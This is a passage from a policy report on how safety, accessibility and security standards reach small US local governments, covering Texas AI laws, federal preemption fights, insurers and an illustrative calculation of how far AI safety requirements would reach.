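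The policy also affects vendors. A records system that stores FBI data has to support the required logins, so a company that wants police customers has to build them in. A small department then gets the feature with the product, but it still has to set up the accounts, train its staff, keep logs and prepare for the audit. Much of that work falls to people who also work patrol shifts.

### Accessible websites

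The Americans with Disabilities Act has long required state and local governments to make their services accessible. The Justice Department began work on a rule for their websites in 2010, dropped it in 2017, took it up again in 2023 and published it in April 2024. The rule requires websites and mobile apps to meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, version 2.1, Level AA. One of the guidelines' criteria requires text alternatives to images, which software can read aloud to blind residents.

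Governments with 50,000 or more residents had until April 24, 2026, to comply with the Department of Justice's accessibility rule, and smaller governments and all special districts had until April 26, 2027. On April 20, 2026, four days before the first deadline, the department postponed the dates to April 26, 2027, and April 26, 2028. In *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), it concluded that it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments. It had expected software to do more of the work of fixing inaccessible content, but found that generative AI could not yet do this reliably at scale.

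A borough of 800 people has to meet the same guidelines as Chicago, though deadlines vary with a government's size. The department estimated that the rule would cost $24.7 billion over ten years, with small governments bearing 53 percent of the total. About $17 billion would fall in the first year, when governments have to fix years of accumulated pages and documents.

The rule covers content that a government provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements," so a county is responsible even for a payment page that a software company built. If the company won't fix the page, the county can switch suppliers or risk a lawsuit. Residents with disabilities can sue under the act, and a court can order changes and make the government pay their legal fees. The law firm Reed Smith advised governments and their contractors to keep working toward the standard despite the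 delay.

No deadline has passed, so there is no compliance rate to report. The early signs for small local governments are poor. A school association surveyed 60 of its members, and many districts expected to need more staff and to struggle with the cost. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small entities within the federal government, wanted the department to exempt some of them or extend the deadlines.

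Disability organizations opposed any delay. They argued that the rule already reflected 14 years of debate, and that a government can be excused from changes that would impose an undue burden. That exemption is a fair answer to the claim that the rule demands the impossible, but it is less useful to a borough with four employees. To use it, the head of the government has to assess all available resources and put the reasons in writing, which takes staff time the borough lacks.

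The department's estimated saving of $2.8 billion is a weak argument for the delay. The calculation covers a fixed ten-year period, so a one-year delay pushes a year of running costs out of it. Without discounting, that accounts for the entire saving. The department did not estimate what residents with disabilities would lose by waiting.

It also objected to the way the rule refers to the guidelines. The rule adopted the 2018 text, but that text links to explanatory pages that editors can change at any time, and the 2018 page now carries a banner marking it as outdated. State voting laws that name an old version of a standard have the opposite problem, because they can block an improved one. A rule that keeps up with the field gives governments less certainty about what they have to do. The department may propose changes to the substance of the web rule before the new dates arrive, so governments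 that complied early can't be sure their work will be enough.

### Free .gov addresses

A web address ending in .gov shows that a site belongs to a real government, because only governments can register one. Residents who know to look for it are harder to fool with a fake town website or email. The General Services Administration ran the registry until April 2021, when the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took over. In 2019, an address cost $400 a year. CISA dropped the fee as one of its first steps to encourage counties to join, according to Conduit Street's *Domain Shift* (2024).

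By early 2024, nearly twenty years after local governments became eligible for .gov domains, fewer than 10 percent had registered one, according to *Continued Adoption of DotGov Domain is Essential* (2024) from NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. Federal figures in Route Fifty's *States, localities should transition to the .gov domain ‘hard stop’* (2023) are consistent with that. More than 9,600 organizations used .gov, of which about 1,200 were states and their agencies and 1,100 were federal. The remaining 7,300 or so, a few of them tribal or regional bodies, equal about 8 percent of the country's 90,837 local governments.

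The share of local governments on .gov is higher if the count leaves out special districts, school districts and townships. The roughly 4,700 cities and city agencies on .gov equal about 24 percent of all cities, towns and villages, though the share of cities must be lower because some have several addresses. StateScoop's *Locals’ .gov adoption is getting better, but still slow* used a similar base of 22,637 counties and cities and found slow progress. Counties seem to have made more progress. Government Technology's *Fewer Than One Quarter of Counties Use Federal Gov Program* found about 22 percent of them on .gov under the old registry. More recently, CyberOhio (2026) found 57 percent of county election websites outside .gov, leaving 43 percent on it. The two county figures cover different kinds of websites, so the growth may be smaller than it looks.

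Small local governments are still behind. Hundreds of Wisconsin jurisdictions were running elections without government domains a month before the November 2026 vote, and small ones had trouble switching because of limited resources, according to *Hundreds of Wisconsin jurisdictions not using cybersecurity best practices* (Shur, 2026).

A .gov address is free, but a local government that switches to one has to move its website and every employee's email, tell residents, and replace business cards and stationery. In *Continued Adoption of DotGov Domain is Essential* (2025), NASCIO asked the federal government to let local governments use homeland security grants for these costs. For a town clerk whose current website works, the move means weeks of extra tasks to prevent a fraud that may never happen.

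NASCIO also wanted to make moving to .gov a condition of federal cybersecurity grants. CISA now says those grants require the domain, but in 2026 JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, described it as a recommended use of the money. Either way, a grant condition would affect only governments that want a grant, and many small towns never apply.

### What the more successful standards share

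| Standard | Who checks | What refusing costs | Work left to a small government | Reach so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting machine guidelines | Accredited laboratories, the federal commission and states | In most states, a manufacturer can't sell an untested machine | Choose a machine, pay for it, train staff | Most machines meet version 1.0; four systems certified to version 2.0 |
| School privacy agreement | Mostly the district itself | The vendor has to negotiate with each district separately | Sign a form and notify the vendor | More than 275,000 agreements; share of districts unknown |
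| FBI data security policy | The agency every year; formal audit every three years | Possible loss of databases and federal grants | Set up logins, train staff, keep records, prepare for audits | Applies to every agency that uses the data; share complying unknown |
| Web accessibility rule | Mainly residents, through lawsuits | Court orders and legal fees | Fix pages and documents; press vendors to fix theirs | First deadline is April 2027 |
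| Free .gov addresses | No one has to check | Possibly a cybersecurity grant | Move website and email; inform residents | Under 10 percent of local governments in early 2024 |

Earlier standards seem to have reached local governments mainly by reducing the work of adopting them or by being hard to refuse. With voting machines and school privacy terms, a supplier does the difficult work once for many governments, so a county does not test its ballot scanner and a school district can adopt privacy terms without drafting them. The police data policy leaves far more work to each department, but refusing it has serious consequences.

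The web rule and the .gov offer show why neither a legal duty nor a low price is enough. The web rule is binding, but it requires the same large amount of work from tens of thousands of governments at once, and the federal government postponed it when many were not ready. A .gov address is free, but a town that ignores the offer won't notice any loss that year. The AI FactSheet is also voluntary, and it relies on vendors who have little to lose by giving vague answers.

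Small governments seem better at buying something that already meets a standard than at carrying out a standard themselves. This fits the body camera record, but five cases can't prove a general rule, and other differences among them could explain the results. Congress paid for many of the voting machines, and the police data policy is decades old, while the web rule dates from 2024. Voting equipment also comes from a few manufacturers, which makes testing every product practical.

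Wide adoption of a standard also doesn't guarantee protection. A voting machine can pass every test and still confuse voters, and a vendor can sign a privacy agreement and then lose the data. Of the five, the police data policy has the strongest check after purchase, because auditors return every three years.

### Where AI is different

Voting machines change slowly, and the certification system depends on that. Hart applied to certify an updated version of its system in August 2025 and received approval almost eleven months later, in June 2026, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Verity Vanguard 1.1* (2026). More than three of those months passed before the commission accepted the application. An AI vendor may replace the model behind its chatbot several times in that period. If every replacement needed a new certificate, cities would either use outdated models or ignore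 the rule.

The commission handles this problem for voting machines by letting manufacturers make limited repairs, such as security patches, to older systems without meeting the new version of the guidelines. A substantially new version of a system needs a new submission. This approach would be harder to apply to AI because a small change can have large effects. If a company switched its chatbot to a newer language model and changed nothing else, the answers to thousands of residents' questions could change overnight.

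Checking the software would also be harder with AI. The commission can keep a trusted build of voting software and compare its fingerprint with that of the software on a county's machine. Many AI products run on the vendor's computers, so the town sees only the answers and has no copy to compare. The vendor would have to report changes or let an outside auditor watch for them.

AI also has no agreed test. A laboratory can feed a voting machine a stack of marked ballots and know what the total should be. Some AI tools could be tested almost as simply, since a plate reader either reads a license plate correctly or does not. But a permit chatbot's score depends on whose questions the tester asks. A tool that ranks families for a caseworker's attention is even harder to test, because people disagree about the right ranking. The web guidelines at least give governments and vendors a common list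 of criteria, even if they argue about which pages explain it.

Testing costs would also affect chatbot vendors differently. A company that sells millions of dollars of voting equipment can afford a $1 million test. Kirkland, Washington, pays about $25,000 a year for its chatbot, so the vendor would need a year's fees from 40 such cities to cover one test at that price. Large vendors could afford it, but small ones might leave the market. A narrower test could cost much less, but someone would first have to decide what it should measure.

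Finally, a county buys a ballot scanner deliberately, through officials who know the state's rules, and the purchase is an obvious time to check for a certificate. Much AI arrives without a purchase, so a list of certified products would miss it unless the list also covered updates and free tools.

The police data policy is easier to adapt in this respect, because much of it governs how agencies handle information. Rules on who may log in, what the system records and when auditors visit still work after a vendor changes its software. These rules don't show whether an AI system's answers are right. But a city could require a log of AI recommendations and staff decisions, and an auditor could check a sample however often the model had changed.

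## Who can bind local governments and their AI suppliers?

Rules about logins, logs and audits won't bind a reluctant town unless someone has the authority to impose them. States have the most authority over local governments, and Texas has ordered all of its local governments to adopt AI standards, though with almost no penalty for ignoring the order. Congress has less direct power, and it has spent much of the past year and a half debating whether to stop states from regulating AI. Insurers have no legal authority, but a small town may find their requirements harder to refuse than those of a state or Congress.

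### What a state can order

A county, city or special district has only the powers that its state gives it. In *Hunter v. Pittsburgh* (1907), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that states may merge or abolish their cities. Some states follow Dillon's rule, under which courts read local powers narrowly. Others grant home rule, which lets cities run their own affairs without the legislature's permission, though the legislature can usually overrule them on matters that concern the whole state. A state can therefore order its local governments to adopt an AI policy, dictate terms for their contracts, or forbid them to regulate AI.

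Cost is a practical limit on state mandates. Since 1979, California's constitution has generally required the state to reimburse local governments for new duties it imposes on them, and Michigan has a similar rule. Legislators in those states have to fund an AI mandate or expect a dispute over who pays for it.

A state law can also bind officers whom a county board can't direct, such as justices of the peace in Texas. State law sets that limit on the board, so the legislature could change it or instruct the officers directly.

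### What Texas requires

Texas passed three AI laws in 2025 that apply to local governments, which the state's technology code defines to include school districts and special districts as well as counties and cities.

| | SB 1964 | HB 3512 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | September 1, 2025 | September 1, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| Who must comply | State agencies and local governments | State agencies and local governments | Private companies and most government bodies |
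| Main duties for local governments | Adopt the state's AI code of ethics and minimum standards; review high-stakes systems; post notices | Train staff and officials in AI every year | No social scoring; limits on identifying people from biometric data |
| Consequence of breaking it | Possible court order | Repay a state grant; no new one for two years | Action by the attorney general |
| Help or money | Free guidance and training materials | Free state course | None |

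The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* is the most ambitious of the three. It required the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, to write a code of ethics and minimum standards, and required local governments to adopt both. The department released a draft code in November 2025, according to Educate Texas' *Texas Artificial Intelligence Policy Landscape* (2025), and its board adopted the final rules in February 2026.

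Under one principle in the code, people must be able to review an AI system's inputs and outputs and to disable a system that produces harmful or inaccurate results, according to *TAC219 General Information*, a summary by the University of Texas at El Paso. This could help a Texas city whose vendor won't let it switch off an AI feature, because the city can now reply that it can't comply with state rules without an off switch. The vendor may still refuse, but it would be refusing a requirement that applies to every local government in Texas.

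The minimum standards apply only to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are meant to make, or to be a controlling factor in, a decision about someone's access to a government service. The standards must require an assessment of such a system's known security risks, performance and transparency before it goes into use, and a new one whenever the system, its data or its intended use changes materially. On paper, that covers AI features that a vendor adds mid-contract.

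Whether it works in practice depends on how the law defines the tools it covers. The law excludes tools that perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for an assessment, so the vendor of a fraud filter could argue that its product only sorts files for a caseworker. The county could reply that the filter can change the outcome, which is one of the tests for a controlling factor. A permit chatbot would probably fall outside the standards and need only a notice.

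Overly broad definitions cause the opposite problem. *The Patchwork Problem* (2026), a review of state AI laws by the law firm Much Shelist, points out that Utah's general definition of AI would cover a spreadsheet with an IF function. If town clerks had to review tools that simple, they would soon stop doing reviews altogether.

### Who pays for ignoring the Texas rules

The sponsor of SB 1964 wanted a "clear, enforceable framework" for government AI, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The framework is fairly enforceable against state agencies and their vendors but much less so against towns.

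| Provision of SB 1964 | State agencies | Local governments |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the code of ethics and minimum standards | Yes | Yes |
| Review high-stakes systems | Yes, in the state's regular technology review | Yes, but hand it over only on request |
| Post the standard notice | Yes | Yes |
| Assess the risk of unlawful harm from high-stakes systems | Yes, or their vendors must | No |
| Report violations to the attorney general | Yes | No |
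| Use the law's procedure for voiding a vendor's contract | Yes | No |

When a vendor breaks the rules, the attorney general sends it a notice. If the vendor does nothing for 30 days, the state agency sends another, and after 30 more days the agency may void the contract. A vendor that loses more than one contract this way can be barred from state agency work. These penalties don't affect a company that sells only to cities and school districts.

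Local governments face no fine. Any resident can file a complaint on the attorney general's website, and the attorney general may ask a court to stop a violation. The provision granting that power doesn't mention state agencies, so on a plain reading it covers a town that never posted its notices. But the attorney general can't use this power to enforce the duty to review high-stakes systems, which is in a different part of the state's code.

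GovTech's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reports that by May 2026 the department had published a notice template called AI System Facts, which governments fill in and post without sending it back for review. Every state agency had completed the technology review, which now includes questions about AI. There seems to be no count of the local governments that have adopted the code or posted a notice, and the law doesn't require the department to produce one.

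The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3512* requires much less but carries a much stronger penalty. Local staff and officials must complete a certified AI course each year if they have access to a government computer system and use a computer for at least a quarter of their duties. County Progress, a magazine for Texas county officials, advises that this includes elected officials. In school districts, only the cybersecurity coordinator must take the course annually, and the district sets the requirements for everyone else.

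A local government that applies for a grant from the governor's criminal justice division must certify that its staff have done the training. If the division finds that they haven't, the government must repay the whole grant and can't get another for two years. This penalty gives a police department that wins a $60,000 grant for radios a strong reason to keep its training records in order, but a water district that never applies for criminal justice money has no comparable reason.

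The state also kept the cost low. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) assumed that governments could absorb any costs with their existing resources. By early May 2026, the department had certified 57 training programs and rejected 21, and it offers its own free course. If the course takes an hour, a town with four employees spends half a working day of staff time on it each year.

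Training can reach even employees who use free chatbot accounts. The certified programs have to teach how AI applies to an employee's job and good practice in using it, but they don't have to cover how to read a vendor's test results.

HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, mostly concerns private companies. It also bars government bodies from scoring residents on their behavior and restricts the use of biometric data to identify people without their consent. The act overrides local ordinances and regulations on the use of AI systems, so a Texas city can't write stricter AI rules for local businesses. The city's rules for its own employees are less likely to be overridden, because SB 1964 requires local governments to have such rules.

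### Laws that stop at the state agency

Some other states' laws on government AI apply only to state agencies. A 2023 Connecticut law, for example, requires state agencies to list and assess their AI systems but does not cover towns. A few laws also apply to local governments, usually for one service or one kind of decision. In 2025, Montana limited state and local governments' use of AI and required human review of some decisions. Ohio gave its school districts until July 2026 to adopt an AI policy, and California requires police agencies to disclose when officers use AI to write reports.

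California's best-known recent measure belongs to the first group. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on March 30, 2026, giving two state departments until July 28 to recommend new certifications for companies that sell to the state. According to Pillsbury's *California Executive Order N-5-26*, vendors would have to attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The order bound no company, and a certification takes effect only if the state adopts the recommendations and writes them into its contracting process.

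Cities and counties are not part of that process, so its requirements do not apply when a California city runs its own solicitation. But cities and counties can buy from many of the state's technology contracts without holding a competition. If the state puts the certification into those contracts, a city that uses them will buy from certified vendors even if it does not know about the order. If the state requires the certification only in solicitations for its own projects, few cities will be covered. For small governments, where the state puts the certification could matter more than which safeguards are on the list.

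An attestation has one advantage over the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet. Pillsbury's lawyers note that a company that fails to live up to its attestation could face fraud claims or claims under the state's False Claims Act. State lawyers could bring such a case without a clerk who understands machine learning. But the attestation describes the company's policies, so it can be true even if a particular product gives wrong answers about building permits.

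Pillsbury's lawyers also think California's certification could influence vendors nationwide. Flock's example gives some reason for doubt, because its customers elsewhere mostly got California's and Illinois's protections as optional settings. A promise about company-wide conduct may be more likely to reach customers in other states, since a vendor can't easily have a policy against misuse in one state and none in another.

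The order also deals with federal blacklists. In early March 2026, the Department of War labeled Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply chain risk. Newsom told the state's chief information security officer to review such designations independently. If the officer clears a company, state agencies may get guidance that they can keep buying from it. That guidance wouldn't be addressed to counties, but a county lawyer unsure whether the county may keep its Claude subscription could cite it.

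Georgia has hired a supplier instead of passing a mandate. In June 2026, it made a deal with the startup Darwin AI to build statewide AI guardrails (Rueter, 2026, *Georgia Will Build Statewide AI ‘Guardrails’ With Darwin*). A contract between a state and a company can't oblige a county to do anything, and neither can the playbook that Georgia's technology agency wrote for cities and counties in November. Both could still help small governments if the state paid for them to use the tools. Georgia would then be providing capacity, which many small governments lack more than they lack rules.

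### What Congress can attach to its money

Congress can't simply order a sheriff to test an AI system. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made local police chiefs and sheriffs run background checks on handgun buyers, because the federal government may not conscript state and local officers to run its programs. The federal government can enforce civil rights law against local governments, which is how the web accessibility rule binds boroughs. It can also regulate the companies that sell to them and set conditions on the money and data it offers.

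The FBI's data security policy is the strongest example of a condition on access to data. Conditions on grants are weaker because a government can decline the grant, and courts expect the terms to be clear in advance and related to the grant's purpose. A federal grant for police technology could require departments to log each search and record false matches, but the condition would not apply to departments that pay for their plate readers with traffic fines.

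The most prominent attempts to influence AI policy with federal money have aimed to discourage regulation. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a moratorium on state AI laws that would take federal funds away from states that kept regulating. The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025) reports that Texas officials feared the proposal would threaten their new AI law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, called it "federal overreach."

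President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws that December. In a NASCIO (2026) statement, state technology officials objected that the order creates uncertainty about federal funding and could lead to costly lawsuits. Local governments have little say in this dispute but could lose money, because they receive a good deal of federal aid through the states.

### Six attempts to override state AI laws

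| When | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November–December 2025 | Override in the annual defense bill | Left out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Justice Department told to challenge "onerous" state laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework for legislation | Recommendations to Congress |
| June 2026 | House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act | Not enacted |
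| September 2026 | Senate draft | Talks stalled |

The moratorium began as a ten-year ban. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the Senate vote in its history of the effort. After that vote, House Republicans considered adding the moratorium to the defense bill. Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded on December 2 that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the idea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

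Later drafts offered federal requirements for AI developers in exchange for preempting state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the House draft on June 4. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years it would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labor groups all objected.

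The Senate draft went further. It would have put a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The power to block models would be the most far-reaching measure for local governments in any of these proposals, because it would apply to free chatbots as well as purchased ones. By September 29, however, the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

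Democrats won both chambers in that election and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. As of early December 2026, no act of Congress overrides state AI laws. The executive order stands, but it can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do so. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that Congress will need votes from both parties to override state laws, even with the White House pushing for it.

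### Would purchasing rules survive an override?

Federal preemption would probably leave state and local rules on government use of AI in place, at least under the versions published so far. The December 2025 order told officials not to recommend overriding state laws on government procurement and use of AI. The March 2026 framework would also preserve rules on a state's own use of AI in procurement or public services, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The House draft targets laws on developing models, which would not include a county rule about who reviews a benefits denial. SB 1964 would therefore mostly survive, while the parts of HB 149 that govern private companies would be more likely to be overridden, depending on the wording.

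The exemption protects a state's own use, but none of this language names cities or counties. A court would probably include them because they are legally part of the state. Adding "or a political subdivision" would remove the doubt.

The other problem is a purchasing rule that tries to control conduct unrelated to the purchase. Courts usually let a government choose its suppliers like any other customer. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), however, the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labor law. The justices saw the refusal as punishment for conduct that federal law already regulated, not as a way to get better goods. A city that requires evidence that its chatbot gives accurate answers is plainly acting as a customer, but a state that boycotts every developer without a safety plan, even for products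 unrelated to the risk, looks more like Wisconsin. California's order could raise this question because it asks for ways to exclude contractors that courts have found violated privacy or civil liberties.

If Congress suspended state laws on model development, purchasing would become one of the main ways for a state to influence the models its governments use. It wouldn't replace those laws, because a state can refuse to buy an untested model but can't use its purchasing power to make the developer test a model that residents use at home.

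### The counties' case

Counties object less to AI rules themselves than to rules that come late, without funding, and from people who don't run county offices. NACo's *2026 Federal Policy Priorities* (2026) says county input is often "missing or delayed" when Washington makes policy, which leads to unfunded mandates and unintended consequences. The complaint predates AI. In August 2026, NACo's newspaper, County News, warned that a recent federal law could shift more than $1 trillion in costs to states and counties over a decade, and that an elections bill would impose immediate unfunded duties on county officials.

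The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 protects local governments only partially. It makes Congress consider the cost of large mandates, but it largely exempts grant conditions and anti-discrimination laws. Those are the two most likely ways for Congress to impose AI duties on counties, so the likeliest duties would get the least scrutiny under the act.

NACo's *AI Policy Advocacy Resource Hub* (2026) calls for an intergovernmental working body, direct funding, local control over land use and voluntary standards for public purchasing. The land-use request concerns data centers more than software. The other requests are sensible. The postponed web accessibility rule supports the counties' argument, since officials might have learned earlier that the deadline was unrealistic if they had asked a few small counties.

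The argument for local control is stronger for some counties than for others. A county with a privacy officer can write rules that suit its residents, but a county whose IT department is one person and a contractor will in practice accept whatever its vendors offer. In that county, vendors mostly make the choices that NACo wants to leave to local governments. Voluntary standards have the same weakness, as the slow adoption of free .gov addresses suggests.

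Without waiting for Congress, NACo could write its own voluntary standard into the contracts of Public Promise Procurement, a purchasing cooperative it backs. The standard would stay voluntary because no county has to use the cooperative, but a small county that did would get the standard without having to interpret it.

### Insurers and risk pools

Most American local governments get at least some of their insurance from a risk pool, which governments set up together to cover one another's claims. A pool pays when its members make mistakes, and it has contact with them that no federal agency has. The TML Risk Pool's *Artificial Intelligence Awareness Training*, for example, lets Texas cities meet the requirements of HB 3512. The pool also condensed the Texas Municipal League's 90-page summary of new laws for its members. A town secretary may first learn of a state AI law from the pool.

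Commercial insurers have begun to treat AI as a risk they may not want to cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion in a vendor's policy could hurt a town even if the town's own coverage is unchanged. If a small company's chatbot gives advice that causes large losses and its insurer won't pay, the company has only its own money to keep its promise to cover the town's losses. A buyer can ask for the vendor's insurance certificate, but certificates often don't list exclusions, so the buyer has to ask about AI directly. Pools write their own coverage documents and can choose whether to follow the commercial market.

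Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether insurers' conditions change behavior. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, insurers raised prices and began asking applicants whether they used multi-factor authentication, and many refused to cover those that did not. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to give up the coverage.

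The effect on security in small governments is much less certain. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. Its study came before the stricter questionnaires had much time to take effect, and it didn't focus on local governments. Nobody seems to have compared small towns before and after their insurers began asking about security. Insurers also have less influence than they appear to, because a town that can't afford the premium or pass the questionnaire may go without cyber coverage.

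Liability insurance for police provides better evidence about small governments. In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017), John Rappaport found that insurers influence departments through model policies, training, audits and prices. Large cities often insure themselves, so this pressure falls mainly on smaller places, which are the hardest to reach with AI rules. The pressure can be severe. In 2010, Maywood, California, lost its coverage after a run of claims against its police, and it disbanded the department and laid off its other employees.

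Insurers would find it harder to write conditions for AI than for login security or policing. They can check whether a login requires a second code, and they have decades of claims showing which police practices lead to lawsuits. They have few AI claims to learn from, and if a town answered yes to "does a person review each decision?", the insurer still wouldn't know how careful the review is. But towns apply for insurance every year, whether or not they have bought anything. An insurance pool that asked its members to list the AI tools that affect residents' benefits, permits or arrests would at least find out about tools that were free or arrived in a software update.

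## Where would an AI safety requirement take hold?

A safety requirement changes how a local government uses AI only if it covers the way the government acquired the AI and someone there complies with it. No one has measured either condition for American local governments. A calculation with invented figures is still useful because some of its results hold for almost any figures.

### How much use a requirement covers

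For each route that a requirement reaches, take the route's share of all AI use and multiply it by the chance that the requirement is met there. The sum is the share of use that the requirement covers:

C = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + …

Here C is coverage, s is a route's share of AI use, and c is the chance of compliance on that route.

Suppose that staff's own accounts make up 30 percent of local governments' AI use, added AI features 30 percent, small purchases 15 percent, cooperative contracts 15 percent and full solicitations 10 percent. A safety clause in local solicitations would reach only the last 10 percent, and at 60 percent compliance it would cover 6 percent of use. At the same compliance rate, the same clause in cooperatives' master agreements would cover 9 percent. A rule on every product sold to governments would reach everything except staff's own accounts, or 70 percent of use, and would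 cover 35 percent even if vendors complied only half the time.

The table repeats the calculation for two other invented mixes. One is for a borough with no purchasing staff. The other weights each use by the harm it could do and assumes that the riskiest systems are more often expensive enough to need a formal contract.

| | First example | Borough | Weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's own accounts | 30% | 45% | 10% |
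| Added AI features | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Small purchases | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| Cooperative contracts | 15% | 5% | 30% |
| Full solicitations | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| **Covered by a solicitation clause (60% compliance)** | 6% | 0% | 18% |
| **Covered by a cooperative clause (60% compliance)** | 9% | 3% | 18% |
| **Covered by a rule on all products sold (50% compliance)** | 35% | 27.5% | 45% |

The product rule ranks first in every column. It covers every route that the two clauses cover, so at equal compliance it can't do worse, whatever the shares are. Compliance with it would have to fall below 13 percent in the first example, or below 20 percent with the harm weights, before the cooperative clause covered more.

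The order of the two clauses is much less certain. Moving three points of use from cooperatives to solicitations reverses it, and applying the harm weights produces a tie. Those weights also triple the coverage of a solicitation clause, so a big city with a purchasing department may get much more from its clause than the 6 percent suggests, although the borough gets nothing from one.

For the borough, the most important choice is how the rule defines a product. If the definition leaves out AI features that vendors add to software they have already sold, the rule's coverage falls from 27.5 to 7.5 percent in the borough and from 35 to 20 percent in the first example.

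Japan comes closest to having actual shares of services by contract type. Its ministry counted about 45 percent of generative AI services under individual contracts and the rest under the provider's standard terms, excluding private accounts. A safety clause in all the individual contracts would cover 27 percent of the services if compliance were 60 percent, while a rule on all products would cover half if compliance were 50 percent.

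Coverage also depends on what counts as compliance. A vendor can return the AI FactSheet without filling in the performance figures. If half the returned forms included figures and a city counted only those, the solicitation clause in the first example would cover 3 percent of use instead of 6.

A rule on use, such as mandatory human review, reaches all five routes, including free accounts. At 35 percent compliance it would cover as much use as the product rule, but it protects people differently. A family applying for benefits needs both accurate software and a caseworker who reads the file. If compliance with the two rules were independent, about 58 percent of use in the first example would meet at least one rule and only 12 percent would meet both. But a well-run county would probably follow both rules and a struggling borough neither, which would raise both the share of use with two protections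 and the share with none.

### Who can enforce what

A county might use software that reads pay stubs and leases and recommends whether to approve an application for rental assistance. Six parties could try to make this safe, and each has power over a different part of it.

| Point of control | Model | Product | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Can test and change the model | Can set terms for companies that build on it, but rarely sees their products at work | Can't ensure that a clerk reviews a benefits decision |
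| Product vendor | Can choose a tested model, but can't usually inspect it | Can test the product and fix it | Can build in a review step, but can't make the review careful |
| Purchasing cooperative | Can refuse products built on untested models | Can require results before an award and remove products that fail | Has no power over the buyer's staff |
| State | Can regulate developers unless Congress overrides it | Can set conditions of sale | Can order human review and audit it |
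| Local policy | Can only decline to buy | Can refuse a product, if someone is able to judge it | Can order review and discipline staff |
| Individual employee | None | Can stop using the product and report it | Does the review, or doesn't |

Of those on the list, only the developer can find out whether its model misreads leases written in Spanish and make a fix that would reach every customer, including people on free accounts. But the developer doesn't know the county's income limits and can't see whether a caseworker opened the file. A rule aimed at developers of language models could also miss some of the tools that worry people most, since plate readers and gunshot detectors can work without a language model.

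The vendor can run the software on the county's old applications and count how often it recommends the wrong decision. The vendor can also lock the "deny" button until the caseworker has opened the pay stubs. A hurried caseworker could still glance at them for a few seconds and press the button, but a log would at least record how long they were open.

A cooperative can demand those test results before it awards a contract and again afterward, but nobody there ever sees a denial letter.

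Only the state has authority at all three levels, but a legislature can require human review in 2,000 municipalities without knowing what happens in any of them. Auditors can narrow that gap. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reports that New York's state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that New York City had only partially carried out recommendations from 2023 on how its government should use AI. This is discouraging for anyone who assumes high compliance, since no American city has more staff to do the work. The audit is also a good example of an outside check, because it didn't rely on the city's own reviewers to volunteer the finding.

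An audit of the rental assistance program can be small. If caseworkers skip the review in one denial out of ten, an auditor who examines 30 randomly chosen denials has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one skipped review (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). This works only if the software's records distinguish reviewing a denial from just clicking through it, so the use rule depends on the vendor meeting a product requirement.

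Local policy is the natural place for rules on how AI is used, but most cities lack the means to enforce them. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* finds that municipalities generally have no mandatory register of algorithms, no standard impact assessment and no dedicated way to complain about an AI-driven decision. Without a register, a county manager may not know which decisions the review rule applies to. Without a complaint route, a tenant whom the software wrongly screened out has to work out alone that software was involved. *AI is creeping into WNC governments* (Walton, 2026) reports that the rules also differ among cities and counties in western North Carolina.

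A city with capable reviewers can cover much more AI use than the calculation suggests. Some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied put free and cheap tools through their own AI review. Such a review could reach every route except added features. Those routes account for 70 percent of use in the first example, so at 60 percent compliance the review would cover 42 percent of use, more than the product rule. The borough can't do this because it has no reviewer. State and cooperative rules therefore matter most to the governments least able to write their own.

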